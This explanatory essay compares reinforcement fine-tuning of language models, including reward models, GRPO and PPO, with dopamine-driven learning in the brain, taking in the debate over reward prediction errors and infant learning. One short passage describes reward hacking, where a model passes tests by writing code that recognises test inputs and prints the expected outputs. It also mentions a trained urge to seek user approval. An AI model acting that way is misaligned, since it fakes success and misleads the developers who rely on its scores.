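# Reinforcement fine-tuning of language models compared with dopamine-driven learning in the brain

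## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Companies build the models behind today's chatbots in two broad phases. They first train a model to predict a vast body of writing, then train it further, partly with rewards. In the reward training, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it produces the better-scored answers more often. This is called reinforcement fine-tuning. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and being rewarded or not.

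Brains change in response to reward too, and the chemical messenger dopamine carries much of the signal. A rat that finds food after pressing a lever presses it more often. A person who enjoys an evening with a new acquaintance tries to arrange another evening together. In both cases, reward teaches a behavior and also creates a desire that wasn't there before.

Whether reinforcement fine-tuning gives a language model motives matters to AI safety researchers, because a model with wants of its own might pursue them in situations its developers never tested. Nobody can reliably identify a model's motives from its inner workings, so researchers argue by analogy with the brain, the best-studied case of reward producing motives. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) even borrows the brain's terminology, calling a small set of units inside language models "dopamine neurons".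 How far to trust the analogy depends on the details of both systems.

### How a language model comes to answer questions

Language models process text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. The word "learning" can be one token, but it more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means changing them.

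In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the network, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, or the whole answer if only finished answers are scored.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The parameters start at random values, and the model works through documents, guessing each token from the ones before it. The penalty for a guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. Zeng and colleagues report that Llama 3, a model family from Meta, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement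 learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual range at 5 to more than 50 trillion. Nobody marks a text as good or bad. When a learner guesses the next input and corrects its errors without any reward, this is called predictive learning.

The result is a base model, which behaves like autocomplete. Lambert, who has helped build several open models, gives the example of prompting the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida in the same year and John McCain's seat in the Senate. This is a sensible prediction, because many documents that start with one officeholder go on to the next.

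Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining, and it usually starts with example answers. People, or sometimes a stronger model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to predict those responses, using the same penalty as in pretraining but different text. For the president prompt, an example would be a short, complete reply. In Lambert's illustration, Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the Llama base model, replies this way, giving the name and then the two terms with their dates. Tülu 3 had also gone through later stages of post-training, so example answers may explain only part of the difference between its reply and the base model's.

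Many qualities that people want in an answer are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule, so developers collect comparisons between answers. Suppose the model gives two answers to the president prompt, one with the name and dates and the other straying into talk about Florida. A rater, originally a person and now often another AI model, picks the first. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any pair of prompt and answer a single score. The predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, raters are predicted to choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

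In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the language model as the agent and the reward model as its environment. This environment is unusual because it immediately estimates what people would think of an answer.

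Developers limit how far this training changes the model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) defines the goal as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is the same model just after its training on example answers. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If training met this goal perfectly, each answer's final probability would be proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, according to the formula in Zeng and colleagues' tutorial. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a rambling one with a probability of 80 per cent and a reward of 0, and a tidy one with a probability of 20 per cent and a reward of 1. If β is 0.5, the tidy answer's probability rises to about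 65 per cent. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Real training only approximates that ideal, but the practical lesson is similar, since a model must produce a good answer before training can reward it. In a simplified setting, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of reward training to whether the base model already gives the wanted behaviour enough probability.

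Verifiable-reward training replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For the president prompt, the program could look for the stored name and return 1 or 0. Developers mostly use the method for mathematics, where the program compares final results, and for code, where it runs tests. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 gave the method its name in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 model made it popular in 2025, and developers have been shifting computing power towards it. Developers still use ratings because many prompts have no checkable answer. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who wants help with an email to a professor about a late assignment. A polite explanation is better than "Professors have to deal with it", but no simple test can establish that.

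An exact check can also fail to measure what its designers wanted. A model can pass every test without solving the problem by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the model's parameters. The model does not ordinarily see it as text. In both kinds of reinforcement fine-tuning, the reward typically arrives once per answer, and an answer may run to thousands of tokens. Working out which earlier step, thought or connection deserves the reward is called the credit assignment problem. Algorithms commonly subtract a baseline, the expected score, from the actual score before they update the model. Some also learn a value estimate, which is a forecast of the reward to come from a given situation. Lambert lists training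 over many turns, in which a model uses tools and sees the results before it continues, as the main development of 2026. This kind of training requires assigning credit across a longer series of steps.

### How a brain learns from reward

A brain learns while the animal is trying to eat and stay safe, with no separate training phase run by somebody else. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience and a smaller part that evolution mostly hard-wired. His account is popular among AI safety researchers. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, gives a short version of it in the magazine Asterisk.

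The cortex, the folded outer sheet, belongs to the learning part. On this account, it learns to model the world largely by predicting incoming sights and sounds and correcting itself when it is wrong. Neuroscientists have not settled how much of the cortex's learning works this way, and Quanta Magazine's *Self-Taught AI Shows Similarities to How the Brain Works* (2022) describes the idea only as something that "might be" behind the success of brains. There is a good reason to expect it of perception, at least. *Is RL involved in sensory processing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if looking at beautiful ocean scenes brought reward, and that reward directly trained the visual system, the visual system would end up interpreting every view as an ocean. Learning by prediction corrects this error because the next input doesn't depend on what the animal would like to see.

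To choose actions, as opposed to predicting what will happen next, the cortex works in loops with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Their main entry point is the striatum, which receives most of the dopamine signal as well as input from the cortex, and helps select actions. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes the basal ganglia as the "actor" of reinforcement learning, the component that chooses actions, and proposes that evolution repurposed the same loops to string words together.

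Dopamine neurons release dopamine at a steady background level, with brief bursts and dips called phasic dopamine. Marblestone recounts that some of these closely parallel a reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected before. An unexpected treat causes a burst, and the absence of an expected one causes a dip. People describe the signal as a broadcast because it reaches many connections at once. That is a simplification, since flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to its own compartments of the insect's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how close a sung note comes to the tutor's song, but the same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a mate.

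Something must also determine what counts as rewarding, from food and warmth to less obvious rewards such as play and exploration. Byrnes attributes much of this to innate circuits in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and in the brainstem beneath it. These circuits have to work before the cortex has learned anything, so they need their own sensory systems. One is the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats without relying on the visual cortex. With different innate rewards, similar learning systems produce squirrels that bury nuts and humans who learn social deception.

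Marblestone finds support for this in a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had stored elaborate instructions there, but the evidence is indirect, and Marblestone, though sympathetic to the theory, calls it far from validated in its details. He is bolder about the general idea, and said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the brain's secret lies in its reward functions, the rules that determine what earns reward, rather than in its architecture.

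In a brain, reward is the internal signal, not the biscuit that triggers it. This signal can produce a learned motivation, which is an acquired tendency to pursue or avoid something. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The person then becomes more inclined to think and act that way in similar situations. Blinking at a puff of air is not a learned motivation because it is a reflex. Knowing who was president in 2006 is not one either, because that knowledge alone doesn't move anyone to act. The definition does not require feelings, so it can apply to a language model. For example, a trained tendency to seek the user's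 approval would qualify if it showed up across many unrelated conversations.

### Two readings of the likeness

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory in CHAI's summary, and Pope explicitly compared brains with language models when Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He argued that both get most of their cognition from predicting their input, and that both then have "a little bit of RL on top" (reinforcement learning) to direct that cognition usefully. He granted one difference, that the brain's reward circuits supervise it throughout life.

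Part of Pope's evidence was that a simple linear formula can predict activity in the brain's language areas from activity inside a language model processing the same text. This supports the predictive half of the comparison but provides little evidence about the reward half. The phrase "little bit" is also out of date. Lambert describes a reinforcement run for Olmo 3.1, an openly documented model, that took about 28 days on 224 processors, with performance still rising when the team had to stop.

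Byrnes thinks the differences matter more than the similarities. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that competent behaviour in brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning, whereas in today's language models it comes largely from imitating the text they learned to predict. He says the brain has no counterpart to the mechanism behind this imitation. He therefore expects lessons from the brain to apply better to some future, more brain-like AI than to current models.

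Their disagreement turns on several narrower questions:

- Does a score on a finished answer change a network in the way that a burst of dopamine changes the striatum?
- Does it matter that a model meets reward only after trillions of tokens of prediction, while an infant has both from birth?
- Does a system that learns to predict what people write take on their motives along with their sentences?
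- Can reward training create new motives, or does it mostly choose among those that pretraining supplied?
- Does reinforcement make a system want reward itself?
- When the same act could come from several motives, which of them does the reward strengthen?
- Are the motivations that developers train in last also the easiest to undo?
- After training ends, does anything in the model still work like dopamine?

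## How close is the training update to the dopamine signal?

In both the classic theory of dopamine and the usual algorithms for reinforcement fine-tuning, the size and direction of a learner's change depend in a similar way on the reward it received minus the reward it expected. But this subtraction is only one part of each system, and neuroscientists no longer agree that dopamine signals the result.

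### Learning from surprise

Psychologists linked learning to surprise well before anyone connected the idea to dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, give a central place to an experiment that Leon Kamin ran on rats in the 1960s. Kamin trained the rats until they had fully learned that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first and kept the outcome the same. The rats did not learn to respond to the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. Psychologists call this blocking. This result ruled out the view that animals simply connect events that happen close together.

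In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into a formula. On each trial, the animal's expectation changes by the learning rate times the error, which is the reward minus the expectation. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is worth 1 and the animal starts out expecting nothing. The first reward produces an error of 1 and raises the expectation to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. After 20 rewards the expectation is about 0.88. If the experimenter then adds a new cue, the error is only about 0.12, so the animal learns little about the cue, which is how the formula explains blocking.

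The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as a single lump, with no clock inside it. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, makes the same kind of correction at every moment. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* gives its error term, the reward prediction error, as

δ = r + V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and V(t) and V(t+1) are the value estimates for the current and next moments. Most versions also shrink V(t+1) a little, because a later reward counts for less. Suppose an animal has learned that a light precedes a drop of juice worth 1. When the light comes on, there is no juice yet, but the expected reward rises from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, no further reward is expected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice never comes, the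 error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in the dopamine neurons of macaques in 1997. The monkeys learned to associate a flash of light with a bit of apple or juice. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the neurons at first did not respond to the light and fired faster when the juice came. After training, they fired a burst as soon as the light went on, and their firing dipped if no juice followed. Dudhabhate and Costa say 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons behaved this way, so many neurons did something else even in the original data.

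The later paper *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the size of the response varies with the gap between the received and the expected reward, and that a delayed reward causes a dip at the usual time and a burst at the new one. Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning, so the strongest support comes from experiments that interfere with it. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's blocking design and activated dopamine neurons with light in genetically modified rats. The rats then learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have kept them from learning about. Other researchers briefly silenced dopamine neurons and produced the effects of a negative error.

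### The update in reinforcement fine-tuning

Most algorithms for reinforcement fine-tuning build on the policy gradient, a rule for changing a policy directly. In its simplest form it reads

change in θ = α × A × ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the learning rate, x for the prompt and y for the answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), has one entry per parameter, showing how a small increase in that parameter would affect the logarithm of the answer's probability. A is the advantage, which is the answer's score minus the baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. If the advantage is zero, the product is zero.

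Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common version of this. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and went on to use it for its R1 model. The algorithm takes one prompt, has the model produce a group of answers to it, scores them all, and computes each answer's advantage as

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that in verifiable-reward training 2 of 8 answers to a maths problem are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets about −0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

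| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, each score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is then also zero, so the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) discards such answers and updates its model only when it has collected enough answers with a nonzero advantage.

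The main similarity between GRPO and the classic account of dopamine is that both compare a reward with what was expected. A correct answer to a problem that the model always solves has no effect, just like juice that a monkey fully expects. A rare success has a large effect. A failure on a problem that the model nearly always solves produces a large negative value, as a missing reward does after a reliable cue.

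GRPO has something like blocking, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all eight answers open with the same word, the two correct answers push that word's probability up with a weight of 1.73 each, the six wrong ones push it down with a weight of 0.58 each, and the pushes cancel. A word that opens only the two correct answers gets a clear push upwards. The model therefore learns from features that distinguish success from failure, rather than from everything present when a reward arrives. With only eight answers, though, a feature can appear in the correct ones by luck.

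Parts of GRPO have little to do with dopamine. GRPO caps how much the objective can gain from raising a token's probability in one round of training, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. This penalty can move the parameters a little even when every advantage is zero.

The two signals also differ in how they represent outcomes that are worse than expected. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, which is why *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes a narrower range for negative errors than for positive ones. The advantage in GRPO has no such floor, and in the table a lone wrong answer gets an advantage as large in magnitude as a lone correct one.

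### Where the expectation comes from, and where it goes

In temporal difference learning, the learner's expectation of reward builds up over trials and persists between them. As *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* explains, this expectation helps the animal select actions that lead to more reward. It also allows a cue that predicts reward to teach new behavior. In the worked example, the light itself produced an error of 1, so if the monkey had to press a button to turn on the light, the light alone could train it to press. Psychologists have known since Pavlov that a cue that predicts food can be used to condition a response to another cue, which they call second-order conditioning.

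GRPO has no such store. It computes the baseline as the mean reward of a handful of answers to one prompt, then discards it after the update. When the same prompt comes up again, the algorithm samples a new group of answers and computes a new mean. The model doesn't use the baseline when choosing what to write, and GRPO gives no credit partway through an answer for making a high reward more likely.

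An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is closer to the brain in this respect. Developers who use PPO train a second network, the value model, to forecast the score from any point in the answer, and they use the forecast as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the language model, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. It is also hard to train to forecast accurately at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the last one. But even PPO's value model is a separate network that doesn't pick any words, and developers can delete it when training ends.

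The group baseline also requires repeated attempts from the same starting point, which no animal can make. In *DeepSeekMath*, the model answered each question 64 times, and the algorithm compared the 64 results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than other algorithms use, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers to the same prompt. A rat at a fork in a maze takes one path and has to judge the result against memory, since it can't go back to the same moment and try the other path.

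Some of the most familiar facts about learned motivation in animals, such as a craving set off by a cue, can be naturally explained by stored values that attach to the cue. GRPO has no step that builds such values. A network might still develop an internal forecast of its own score because that helps it answer well, but researchers would have to examine the model itself to find out, not just the algorithm.

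### Where each signal lands

In the brain, the dopamine signal acts mostly at the connections that carry input from the cortex to the striatum. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes it as a teaching signal that adjusts how easily these connections strengthen or weaken. The signal carries little information about which connection should change. That information comes from the connection's recent activity, which leaves a temporary chemical trace, and dopamine has to arrive before the trace fades. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, Yagishita and colleagues (2014) found in slices of mouse brain that this window closes after about two seconds.

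A theory of dopamine has to explain how an animal learns from a reward that comes long after the cue. Temporal difference learning explains this with stored values. The reward raises the value of the moment just before it, which then raises the value of the moment before that, and so on back to the cue.

Dopamine also reaches the cortex. In *Cortical remodelling induced by activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) repeatedly played rats a tone while stimulating the midbrain region that holds many of the dopamine neurons. The area of auditory cortex that responded to the tone grew. Reward signals can therefore change how the cortex represents the world, as well as train the striatum.

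The training update in a language model can change any parameter that the developers have left trainable, so it has no comparable target region. The same parameters hold the model's knowledge of grammar and geography and its tendency to choose one answer over another. How much they change is a different question, but the model's design does not separate knowledge from choice, whereas the division between cortex and striatum partly does.

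The update is also far more exact than a burst of dopamine. The advantage is a single number for the whole answer, much like a dopamine signal that reaches many connections at once. The gradient then gives the contribution of each of billions of parameters to the answer, which the brain's local traces can only approximate. In the formula, A roughly corresponds to dopamine, but the match between ∇ log π and the traces is weak.

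Timing also differs. The software stores the whole answer, so the update can reach every token, and there is no time window within which the reward must arrive. But standard GRPO gives every token of a correct answer the same advantage, even tokens in a wrong turn that the model later had to fix. The DeepSeek team also tried scoring each reasoning step. Each token then gets the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it, so earlier successes don't count towards its score. This is a little closer to how reward works in an animal, where learning also runs backwards from the outcome.

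### What does dopamine encode?

The comparison so far has assumed that the classic theory is correct. Over the past few years, several groups have argued that it is wrong about what the dopamine signal encodes, and their alternatives would correspond to the training update in different ways.

The most direct challenge came from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that an animal learns by looking back when something important happens and checking which cues came before it more often than chance would explain, rather than by predicting forwards from a cue. In their model, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. The animal then uses Bayes' rule, a formula for reversing a conditional probability,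 to turn what it has found into a prediction. If a bell comes before every reward, but bells are twice as common as rewards, the chance of a reward after a bell is 1 × ½, or one half.

The team ran eleven tests in which the two theories make different predictions, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the classic signal is clearest. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The classic theory predicts that the dopamine response starts high, because the first drops are the most surprising, and falls as the mice learn to expect sugar there. Instead, the response rose in every animal. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so it is hard to argue that the response rose because they were learning to like sugar. The classic theory also predicts a larger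 response when a drop arrives sooner than usual, but the response was larger after a longer wait.

In another test, mice had learned that sugar followed a tone after 3 seconds, and the researchers permanently changed the delay to 9 seconds. Under the classic theory, the tone should then lose some value because the reward comes later. The mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. When the tone stopped predicting sugar, the mice stopped licking in response to it, but their dopamine neurons kept responding.

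A second paper from the laboratory is about the learning rate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice on a tone followed by sugar water, with a gap of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice began to lick in anticipation after an average of 94 trials with the short gap and 8.8 with the long gap. The total training time was about the same, so about ten times as many trials in that time did not speed up learning. Dopamine responses to the tone showed the same tenfold difference, appearing after 36 trials with the short gap and 3.6 with the long gap.

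In the Rescorla–Wagner example, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 brings the expectation past 0.6 after nine trials, however far apart the trials are. To fit the mice, the learning rate would have to be about 0.1 for the long gap and 0.01 for the short one, but nothing in the formula makes it depend on the gap. Burke and colleagues also left out the sugar on half of the trials, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. The mice then needed about 45 rewards instead of 94. Neither fewer trials per day nor extra time in the apparatus without rewards explained the effect. The rule was less accurate at a gap of one hour, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials and the mice took 3.6.

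Most experiments use well-trained animals, but Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, studied learning from the beginning. They tracked the licking, whisking, pupils and body movements of nine mice that were learning that a tone preceded sweetened water. They then compared two kinds of learning rule. One learns values, as in the classic theory. The other adjusts behaviour directly and belongs to a family called REINFORCE, the original policy gradient method. The second rule fitted the mice better.

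The fuller model has an error signal, based on how quickly the mouse collects its water, and a separate signal that sets the size of each update (the learning rate). The second signal looked like the recorded dopamine. When it carried the error instead, the simulated mice did worse. In the real mice, the dopamine response to water in the first 100 trials was unrelated to the later response to the tone, but mice with larger early responses to water ended up collecting it more slowly (a correlation of 0.81). Artificially activating dopamine neurons at natural levels also had effects that fitted a learning rate better than an error. These results come from only nine animals and one behavioural task, so they can't settle what dopamine does in general.

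Some dopamine signals may be unrelated to reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, in mice that had to respond to sounds by moving left or right. Dopamine there tracked the difference between the movement the mouse made and how strongly the situation had predicted it. This signal strengthens whatever the animal does repeatedly in a given situation, whether or not the action is rewarded, and so can form habits.

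Dudhabhate and Costa also describe cases in which dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of about the same value. A single measure of reward value can't explain this, because the value barely changes. GRPO has no counterpart to this response, since a correct answer scores 1 whether the model used its usual method or a new one.

### How the defenders reply

*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* comes from one of the laboratories that defend the classic theory. It points out that temporal difference learning is a family of models. Jeong and colleagues tested only simple members of that family, and versions with other settings can explain some of their data. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud neuroscience programme in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had repeated their tests and could explain most of the data with reward prediction errors,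 though he had not yet published the work.

The defenders also have evidence that challenges ANCCR. In a 2020 study, mice ran towards a reward in virtual reality, and the researchers suddenly teleported them closer to it or further away. Dopamine jumped with the forward teleports and dropped with the backward ones. The V(t+1) − V(t) part of the formula predicts this, since only the prospect of a reward had changed. Jeong and colleagues claimed that ANCCR reproduces the result, but the author ran their code and disagrees. In trained animals, dopamine also dips more after a missing reward when the reward was more likely, and the author argues that ANCCR needs arbitrary assumptions to produce this.

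Burke and colleagues later found that the response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, while these dips emerged only after about 107. If both came from the same stored value, they should develop together, so this is evidence against the standard version of the classic theory. The theory could still fit the result if animals learn whether a reward is coming before they learn exactly when.

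In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri complains that researchers fit each new finding with a different version of the reward prediction error theory, and that no single version covers them all. His main example is the slow rise in dopamine that some experiments show as an animal nears a reward it fully expects. In the original theory, this ramp should disappear with training. Modified versions allow it, but only with extra assumptions. His criticism is fair, although his own model also needed further assumptions to explain an experiment that challenged it. Qian and colleagues had found that unannounced extra rewards weaken a learned link between cue and reward more than announced ones do, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds that animals may group different cues together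 when all of them lead to the same reward.

Dudhabhate and Costa expect the classic theory to be "significantly improved or abandoned altogether". They also call the basic finding, that dopamine signals can closely resemble reward prediction errors, one of the most replicated in neuroscience. Both statements can be true because most of the disputed results come from untrained animals or from tasks designed to distinguish between the theories. In simple tasks with trained animals, the theories make mostly the same predictions.

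### Which parts of the parallel are at stake?

The claim that a fully expected reward teaches little does not depend on which theory of dopamine is correct. Psychologists established blocking from behaviour, without measuring dopamine, and Jeong and colleagues report that simulations of ANCCR also produce it. An argument about language models that relies only on this claim can use any of the theories.

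The claim that the advantage in GRPO is a counterpart of dopamine is much more open to challenge. If Coddington and colleagues are right, the brain's learning rule is closer to reinforcement fine-tuning than the classic theory suggests, because both adjust a policy directly. But dopamine would then correspond to α, the step size, and the brain would have to compute the counterpart of the advantage, A, somewhere else. A burst of dopamine would increase how much the brain learns, without indicating whether the outcome was better than expected.

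On the ANCCR account, dopamine learning and GRPO both wait for an outcome and then work backwards. GRPO compares correct answers with wrong ones to pick out the features that go with success, which resembles a search for causes. But GRPO's update doesn't depend on timing, so eight answers produce the same update whether they are generated in a second or over a day. Burke's mice, by contrast, learned ten times as much from a reward when rewards were ten times further apart. On that evidence, one can't infer how strong a model's tendencies will be by comparing the number of rewards it received with the number an animal received.

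If part of the dopamine system works as Greenstreet and colleagues describe, its closest counterpart in a language model is pretraining, not reinforcement fine-tuning. They describe an error equal to the action taken minus the action predicted. This is almost exactly what drives learning in pretraining, which shifts the model's output towards the token that came next and away from the others in proportion to their predicted probabilities. One difference is that the mouse strengthens its own habits, while the base model picks up the habits of the people who wrote its text.

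## When does reward enter, and what has been learned by then?

A language model has already picked up those habits and most of its knowledge by the time it receives its first reward. In human babies, by contrast, reward affects behaviour within days of birth, when the cortex still has nearly everything to learn, and then influences what the cortex learns about.

### Two timelines

In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer tested ten babies, all younger than three days, with a nipple that controlled a tape player. Babies suck in bursts and rest in between. For half of the babies, a longer rest than usual played a recording of their own mother reading a story, and a shorter rest played a recording of another woman. The researchers reversed the rule for the other half. Eight of the ten babies changed the length of their rests in the direction that played their mother's voice.

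The voice probably appeals because it is familiar. The baby has heard it, muffled, for weeks in the womb, according to *Newborns who calm at their mother's voice*, The Artful Parent's account of the study for parents. *Newborns' Preference for Female Voices as a Function of Spectral Composition* (Spence, 1984) cites earlier evidence that fetuses can hear in the last three months of pregnancy and that newborns prefer sounds they heard then to new ones. But being able to tell sounds apart isn't enough to make them rewarding. Newborns can distinguish unfamiliar whispering voices, but they don't change their sucking to hear a whisper.

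In DeCasper and Fifer's study, a two-day-old baby would already change its behaviour to get something it liked, after only a little earlier learning. The study was small, with ten babies, and did not measure dopamine.

The baby's dopamine system is working by then but far from complete. Dopamine neurons appear in the first months of pregnancy, but the fibres that carry dopamine into the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control, keep growing through adolescence. In 2018, Cecilia Flores's laboratory at McGill University showed this growth in mice by marking dopamine fibres in the striatum at the start of adolescence and later finding marked fibres in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers can't do this experiment on human teenagers, and the evidence for monkeys and people comes from comparing brain tissue from individuals of different ages.

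Reward learning and predictive learning therefore overlap throughout childhood, but unevenly across the brain. The striatum has dopamine from the beginning, while the prefrontal cortex receives some of its supply only after a person has spent ten or more years learning about the world.

In the standard recipe for a language model, pretraining ends before reward learning begins. Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. A child meets fewer than 100 million words before the teenage years, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. On those figures, Llama 3 had predicted over 100,000 times that many words before its first reward.

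In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on example answers and trained a base model directly with verifiable rewards. The model had still been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens before it received its first reward.

### Choosing what to learn from

A baby who likes faces looks at them more, so its cortex gets more practice at predicting faces than ceilings. Reward can therefore affect predictive learning by changing where the eyes point, without directly changing any connections in the visual cortex.

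A central idea of the theory Marblestone sets out in Asterisk is that the hard-wired part of the brain controls what the learning part learns from, and when. Evolution could not simply reward survival or reproduction, because an animal would die or fail to mate before it learned anything from the signal. So evolution rewards playing and exploring, which bring no immediate benefit but expose a young animal to things it will need to know about.

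The article also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which learns to recognise hands and gaze direction from crude innate signals. The model starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is probably a hand, so these events give the model examples of what hands look like. People tend to look towards hands, so the model, which also has an innate face detector, can then learn which way a person is looking. An infant who can follow a parent's gaze can attend to the same things as the parent, which helps with imitation and with working out what other people think. Ullman's signals direct attention and label examples, so they are broader than reward in the strict sense. The model shows only that learning in this sequence could work, not that babies learn this way.

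Pretraining has no such loop. Developers choose the text according to their own preferences. They collect it, filter out what they consider poor, decide how much code or mathematics to include, and shuffle the documents. A model that is still bad at chess notation halfway through pretraining can't select more chess, and simply gets the next document in the queue.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is closer to the child's situation because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. When it uses tools, its choices also determine what it reads next, since different searches bring up different pages. But developers commonly exclude the text a tool returns from the update, so the model learns which searches lead to good scores but not to predict what the pages contain. By contrast, a toddler who opens a cupboard learns both that opening it is fun and what is inside.

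A 1963 experiment on kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that this difference could matter. They raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in complete darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. They then put each pair in a small round room with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a central post. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end of the same bar, so each step the first kitten took moved the second an equal distance. Both saw nearly the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

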